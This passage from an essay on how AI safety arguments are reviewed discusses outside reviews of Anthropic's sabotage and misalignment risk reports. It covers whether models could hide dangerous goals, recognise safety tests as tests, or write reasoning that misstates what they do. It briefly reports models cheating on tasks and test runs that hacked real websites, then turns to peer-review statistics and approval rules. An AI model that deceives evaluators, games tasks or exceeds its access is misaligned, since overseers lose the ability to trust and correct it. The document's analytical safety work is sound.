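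The discussion did change one person's mind about a question of method. Christiano wrote that researchers should find the hardest concrete difficulties they can and work on those. Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely might itself be the hard part, in which case this approach would miss it. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty, show how it makes particular approaches fail, and revise the picture if the examples turn out wrong. He did not mean that the difficulty had to be stated formally. Wentworth largely accepted this, probably in part because the disagreement was about the meaning of one word.

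### Two reviews of Anthropic's first risk report

Companies have more at stake than researchers who propose plans, because their safety arguments concern models already in use. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of *sabotage* by its model Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model might take by itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. It also asked for two reviews, to test how outsiders and insiders might hold it to account in future.

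A separate team inside Anthropic wrote one of the reviews of the report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, the team had all the same information as the people who wrote the report, checked their facts and repeated many of their analyses. It disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

METR, which began as a team within ARC, wrote the other review. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what its reviewers could see. They had a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the model, and the full text of the report, including passages that the public version leaves out. They also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. METR had interviewed only one by the time it published, so this check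 was fairly weak.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It also agreed about each of the nine routes to catastrophe that Anthropic had considered. But it only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind the conclusion: that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR thought Anthropic had been too quick to assume that bad motives would show up in the model's written reasoning, and too confident that the model had not recognised its safety tests as tests.

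Some of the rejected arguments were less important. Anthropic had cited how easily users can trick Opus 4 into ignoring its rules as a sign that its abilities are limited. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, since a very capable model might be just as easy to trick. Dropping that argument barely weakens Anthropic's case, because its other evidence of limited abilities was much better.

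METR sorted its objections by their effect on the conclusion. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a *significant* issue creates real uncertainty about a supporting claim but does not change the conclusion, and a *critical* issue would probably change it. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version had 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR found no critical issues.

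The most useful exchange began when METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since rewarding or punishing that text can make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No method of combining the two reviewers' verdicts could have produced this correction, because both reviewers agreed with the conclusion anyway.

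The report's core team largely agreed with the two reviews, but Anthropic stated that the team "does not endorse every concern raised in the two reviews". More time and discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements, but the team published the report and both reviews without waiting for a consensus. Readers could therefore see which objections remained, but they had to decide for themselves who was right, often without the private evidence.

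### The reviews of March and May 2026

Anthropic wrote a similar report about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 version. METR again read the full text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR reviewed the new version in March. The table shows METR's view of the four main claims each time.

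| Anthropic's claim | February version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. The company's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in this model | Agree | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
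| 4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Agree |

Claim 2 is much less reassuring without claim 3, because finding no problems is reassuring only if the search would have detected them. METR doubted that it would, because the model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial, and because several known kinds of bad behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, made METR suspect that the assessment had missed others. In a strict argument map, an unanswered doubt counts as a defeater, so everything that depends on claim 3 would become unsupported. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

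METR could do so partly because it had evidence from outside the argument. The public had by then been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that evidence.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that, within three months and with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had changed their answers after someone followed up with them. Three had first thought it likely, and two had thought it already possible.

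METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on these five people. They may have misread the question, but nobody outside the company can tell without a description of the follow-up. Either way, questioning only these five again has the same flaw as the Delphi rule that only outliers have to justify their answers. It would have been fair to question all 16 and publish both sets of answers.

Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections and complicated others. METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It reduced this to a minor concern after Anthropic shared more details of an automated scan of those tasks, including that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of the ones it missed. In another case, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had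 probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

The revision led METR to remove two of its eight significant issues and six minor ones. One of the two was that Anthropic's argument for claim 1 concentrated on reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training could also give a model bad goals. METR still recommends that readers use its review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it. This is sensible, because if a reviewer publishes only the final review, readers can't distinguish a company that fixed ten serious problems from one that never had them.

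METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D in any field was very low. METR again had some non-public material for its review. It thought that the employee survey provided little evidence, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

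METR said it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed anyway because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field, suggested that the model could not do so. Anthropic planned changes in response, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still criticized the survey and the missing possibility.

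### Later reports and their reviewers

The next report appeared in August 2026 without an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz noted with some disappointment in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request one but had not used it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does contain Claude's review of the section on misalignment. An AI reviewer can read a long document closely, and Mowshowitz found that Claude had raised one of his own concerns, that the company may have influenced the tests it uses to measure its models. But Claude was reviewing an argument about other Claude models, which may well share its blind spots.

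Mowshowitz is an outside critic who writes long blog analyses of such documents and has no special access. He agreed that the risk was probably low, at least for the kinds of catastrophe that Anthropic considered, but rejected several of the arguments. One was that it is enough to list eight routes to catastrophe and deal with each. He argued that if the company designed its precautions for those eight, its success with them is little evidence that it would handle a ninth that nobody listed. He also doubted that the company would notice a badly behaved model, since only a retrospective review had revealed that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, which included three hacks of real websites.

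He also complained that Anthropic sometimes conceded a version of his objection but left its conclusion unchanged. That is a fair worry about any "limitations" section, though Anthropic did adjust its conclusion in one case. Its claims together implied a "very low" risk, but it raised the final rating to "low" to allow, at least roughly, for being wrong about them.

METR's reviews came later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published the following week, Mowshowitz (2026) describes METR as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

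METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than a weak supporting argument, because a company sets such a threshold to act before the risk becomes high.

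Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep the information from competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

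### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

In all these reviews where METR's verdict is clear, it accepted that the risk was low but rejected part of the argument for that conclusion. These positions are consistent, and several reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI similarly rejected one premise without rejecting the worry. But a reader who sees only "METR agrees" will miss that in May 2026 it agreed in spite of the report it was reviewing.

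The agreement may also look more impressive than it is. Anthropic could have vetoed the March and October 2026 reviews, so the public record might leave out harsher ones. There is no sign that this happened. METR said that no conclusions changed during the company's checks, and the May review is unflattering. Still, these reviews cover one company, come mostly from one organisation, and don't show how other developers would handle criticism.

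Nobody used a formula to combine the objections. METR's grades come closest, but they rate each issue separately. Suppose each of the eight significant issues in the February version had a 5% chance of overturning the conclusion. If the issues were independent, the chance that at least one would overturn it would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The real figure should be lower because the issues overlap. For example, METR's doubts about three of the routes to catastrophe all rest on its doubts about the alignment assessment. METR's overall verdict presumably allows for this, but the grades don't show how. It would help if reviewers also estimated the chance that all their objections together would change the conclusion.

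The review process also had no editor. With the risk reports, the company that wrote the argument decided which objections to accept and what to revise, and METR could only publish its disagreement. In ARC's contest, by contrast, the organisers judged the counterexamples, and after Soares's critique readers could decide for themselves.

Timing is probably the biggest obstacle to copying this approach. In March and May 2026, METR relied partly on the fact that people had already used the model without disaster. Reviewers who must decide before a release don't have that evidence. If the five reviewers of the checker found its supporting argument as weak as METR found Anthropic's in May, they would have no record of safe use to rely on, and the sensible verdict might be to reject it.

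## From verdicts to a decision on a new idea

METR could publish its objections and leave the decision to Anthropic, but the editor of the checker proposal must make a decision with three verdicts against and two in favour. Counting the verdicts makes sense only if they depend mostly on the proposal and not on who reviewed it.

### How much depends on who reviews

The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have measured this twice by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

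| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 27%.

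Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if we don't count cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. Senior reviewers later read the other committee's reviews of some of the split papers. In 48% of their answers they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But some splits happened because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

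Decisions about the best papers were the most arbitrary. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead uses public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The estimate for 2017 to 2025 is 20–25%, with no clear trend. It may be a little low, because the method gave 22% in a comparison with the 2021 experiment, where the true figure was 27%.

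Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers did not correlate with their citation counts. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. They also warn against treating agreement as proof of accuracy, since two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree and both be wrong.

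Reviewers of grant applications may agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the application. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed from one another. Two people could therefore find the same faults and give very different scores.

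Discussion made this harder to notice. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides from the same project, reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after they talked, but between panels it was −0.05. Each panel had reached its own consensus, but the panels agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. An editor who watched only one panel would have thought the discussion had worked.

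*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva and colleagues, 2021) objects that a study of top-quality applications will often find agreement near zero, even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range of applications. The objection is fair, because good applications are harder to rank than to separate from bad ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best.

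A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers the full range, with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Differences between applications explained only 18–29% of the variation in individual scores. The funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application for the average score to reach 75% reliability, a common standard for good reliability. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. Stable habits, such as being harsh, explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so retraining or replacing particular reviewers probably wouldn't help much.

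*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports the opposite for a European Union research programme, where reviewers agreed closely even before they discussed the proposals. This may be because most of the proposals were good. If two reviewers give nearly everything an 8 or a 9, they agree closely but do little to help the funder choose. Similarly, in Norway, the funder whose reviewers differed least also had the least reliable scores, because its applications all received similar scores.

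Five scores are therefore a weak basis for a decision on the checker. The editor will learn more from the reasons behind them, especially if one reviewer has found a fault the others missed.

### Why a new idea may score badly

A safety proposal is often unlike anything its reviewers have seen, which may count against it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau et al., 2016) studied this in a real grant competition at a medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals about hormone-related diseases, and 142 faculty members each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, with the names removed. A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords, and a proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in published research.

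After adjustments for topic, the author's record and other features, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel. That is about one standard deviation, but the estimate assumes a linear relationship, and the actual relationship isn't linear. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while among conventional proposals a little more novelty raised the score.

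Reviewers also scored proposals about a point lower when the subject was very close to their own research than when it was very distant. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. If so, a specialist who gives a 5 and an outsider who gives a 7 may agree about everything they both noticed.

Nobody knows whether the novel proposals deserved their low scores. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know. But the researchers could not assign novelty at random, and very new ideas may fail more often. Reviewers may also be reacting to risk. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, a risky approach worsened a proposal's average overall score from 1.95 to 3.49, where 1 is best, while its innovation score changed only from 2.08 to 2.33.

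Seeing other people's scores may add to the problem. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments in two medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Reviewers gave a score out of 8 or 9, then saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other reviewers. Compared with people who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

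The size of this difference is uncertain. Reviewers who started with a very high score could see only lower ones, and those who started with a very low score could see only higher ones. Among reviews with middling first scores, which could go either way, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a gap small enough to be chance. The gap was wider, 0.91 against 0.51, when Lane and colleagues compared reviews by the same person. They didn't test whether novel proposals lost more than conventional ones. They infer that they did because reviewers who saw low scores looked for weaknesses, which should favour proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths.

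Averaging could have a similar effect. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that funders usually average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone. An idea that two reviewers love and three dislike can average a lower score than one that all five find acceptable.

Caution about new ideas makes sense when a mistake could be dangerous, but much less sense when the decision is whether to spend a few weeks testing one.

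### How many approvals to require

In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled organisations whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one of several people can approve it, even if others reject it. A hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. The better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

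Suppose each of five reviewers independently rejects a fatally flawed proposal 40% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time. The chance that all five approve is 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% for a flawed proposal and 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% for a sound one. The table compares requiring unanimous approval with weaker requirements.

| Approvals required out of five | Flawed proposals that pass | Sound proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
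| One | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| Three (a majority) | 68% | 94% |
| Four | 34% | 74% |
| Five | 8% | 33% |

None of these rules works very well. A majority vote passes two-thirds of the flawed proposals, and requiring unanimity blocks two-thirds of the sound ones. If half of all proposals are flawed, about 19% of unanimously approved proposals are still flawed.

Unanimity gives even less protection when reviewers share blind spots. Suppose half of the fatal flaws are easy to see, so each reviewer rejects the proposal 70% of the time, and half are hard to see, so each rejects it only 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but the chance that all five approve a flawed proposal rises from 8% to

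0.5 × 0.3⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30%.

### Checking objections before counting them

Requiring unanimous approval loses many sound proposals because a single mistaken reviewer can block one. With five reviewers, there is a 67% chance that at least one will reject a sound proposal. The editor can avoid this by investigating each supposedly fatal objection before counting it.

Suppose every reviewer who votes to reject names a fatal objection, and investigation always reveals whether it is true. One confirmed objection is then enough to reject the proposal, however many reviewers approve it. False objections no longer block a proposal, so every sound proposal passes. If reviewers who reject a flawed proposal always name its real flaw, only 8% of flawed proposals pass, the same share as when approval must be unanimous.

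That 8% is probably too optimistic. Reviewers who reject 20% of sound proposals by mistake will presumably make similar mistakes about flawed ones, and those objections will be dismissed once investigated. If each reviewer rejects 40% of flawed proposals, they would then find the real flaw only 25% of the time, because 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is close to the rate at which reviewers caught planted errors in medical papers. The chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.75⁵, or 24%.

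On these figures, requiring unanimity would be a mistake even for a cautious editor, although it would let through fewer flawed proposals than checking. If half of all proposals are flawed, a wrong approval must be more than about 4.2 times as bad as a wrong rejection for unanimity to do better than checking. At that point, rejecting every proposal would do better still.

But checking objections takes time. Among 100 proposals, half of them flawed, the five reviewers would raise about 100 false objections and find the real flaw in about 38 proposals. Checking these 138 objections at two days each would take 276 days, more than one person's working year. An editor can save time by starting with objections that are easy to check and likely to be true, and stopping work on a proposal as soon as one proves fatal.

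Investigators also make mistakes. The next table assumes that each false alarm is a different objection and that the editor investigates the real flaw only once, even if several reviewers report it.

| Quality of the investigation | Flawed proposals that pass | Sound proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 24% | 100% |
| Confirms 80% of true objections and 10% of false ones | 35% | 90% |
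| Confirms half of each, like a coin toss | 37% | 59% |

The fairly good investigation in the middle row is still much better than a majority vote. The coin toss is worse than requiring four approvals, which passes 34% of flawed proposals and 74% of sound ones. An investigator who confirms every objection in effect applies the unanimity rule, and one who dismisses every objection approves everything, which is a good reason not to let the proposer check the objections alone.

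The NeurIPS organisers used a simple version of this approach in 2021 for papers reviewed by two committees. They accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. Fatal flaws ruled out only four papers that one committee had accepted. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, so they agreed on conditions for acceptance, and both papers were eventually accepted. The rule suits a conference because accepting one more weak paper does little harm.

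When an investigation can't settle an objection, a conference can still accept the paper, but a laboratory about to rely on the safety method usually should not go ahead.

### Four decisions that need different amounts of confidence

"Should we accept this proposal?" can refer to at least four decisions: whether the editor should fund a study, ask for a revision, allow a limited test, or let a laboratory rely on the proposal for a dangerous system.

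Suppose relying on the checker would be worth 20 units to the laboratory if it is sound, and would cost 200 if it has a fatal flaw. If *p* is the probability that it is sound, relying on it is worthwhile when

20*p* > 200(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 91%.

Now suppose a study that costs 1 unit would reveal for certain whether the checker is sound. The laboratory would use the checker only if it passed, so the study is worthwhile when

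20*p* > 1, which means *p* > 5%.

The reviewers' verdicts give a rough value for *p*. With the rejection rates used above, an approval is 0.8 / 0.6 = 4/3 times as likely for a sound proposal as for a flawed one, and a rejection is half as likely. If half of all proposals are flawed, the odds that a proposal is sound start at 1. Two approvals and three rejections change them to (4/3)² × (1/2)³ = 2/9, which is a probability of about 18%.

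| Approvals out of five | Chance that the proposal is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 81% |

On these figures, one approval out of five is enough to justify the study, but even unanimous approval is not enough to justify relying on the checker. If a panel rejects the checker by three to two, the editor therefore has good reason to study it and to wait before depending on it.

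Real studies can be wrong. If a study passes 10% of flawed checkers but never fails a sound one, a pass would raise the probability that a checker is sound from 18% to 69%, still short of 91%. A pass in a second, independent study would raise it to 96%. The laboratory still gains slightly on average, even after paying for a second study whenever the first is passed and allowing for the 1% of flawed checkers that pass both.

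Uncertainty about an objection can also make a study more useful. If everyone already knew that the two models shared serious blind spots, there would be little point in testing for them. The checker is unsafe to rely on because nobody knows how serious the overlap is, and that is also why the overlap is worth measuring.

A funder doesn't have to make an all-or-nothing choice either. An article on *funding decision making systems* describes a 2012 idea from De Los Reyes and Wang to let an application's ratings determine what percentage of the requested money it receives. Small differences in unreliable scores then matter less. But this works better for projects that can be scaled down, because half the money for a test of the checker might pay for a sample too small to show anything.

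Whether to ask for a revision depends mostly on whether the proposer can fix the fault. A correct objection that is fatal to the current version can be a reason to reject that version and ask for another. Whether to run a limited test depends mainly on how much damage an unnoticed mistake could do before someone finds it and reverses the decision.

The burden of proof also depends on the decision being made. A critic who wants to stop a small study should have to show that it is very unlikely to be useful. When a laboratory wants to rely on the checker, the proposer should have to show that each possibly fatal objection is false, or that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

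### What the editor could decide about the checker

All five reviewers' verdicts can stay the same while the editor gives different answers to the four questions.

| Decision | What matters most | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a study | Researchers can test for shared blind spots within weeks | Yes |
| Ask for a revision | Claim B is probably false as worded, and the cost estimate leaves out people's time | Yes |
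| Run a limited test | Mistakes must come to light before they do much harm | Yes, on reports whose results someone will confirm in another way |
| Rely on it for a dangerous system | The objections from Reviewers 1 and 2 are still open, and either could be fatal | No |

The study could be the joint test that Reviewers 2 and 4 might design. If the checker missed far more of the first model's faults than of the faults people made, that would confirm Reviewer 2's objection, and the editor could stop there. If the gap was small, the editor could move on to Reviewer 1's objection and the limited test.

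Reviewer 3's objection needs different treatment because high costs might make the checker a poor use of money without making it dangerous. A laboratory with a larger budget could reasonably decide to pay. The costs would matter for safety if overworked staff dismissed the checker's alarms without reading them. The limited test could measure this by timing the staff and mixing in some reports with known faults.

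The editor should publish the "no" to the last question along with the results that would change it, such as a rate of missed faults on real reports below a set maximum. The editor should choose this maximum before the tests. Any later approval should name the two models it covers, because Reviewer 2's objection could apply again to a new version of either one.
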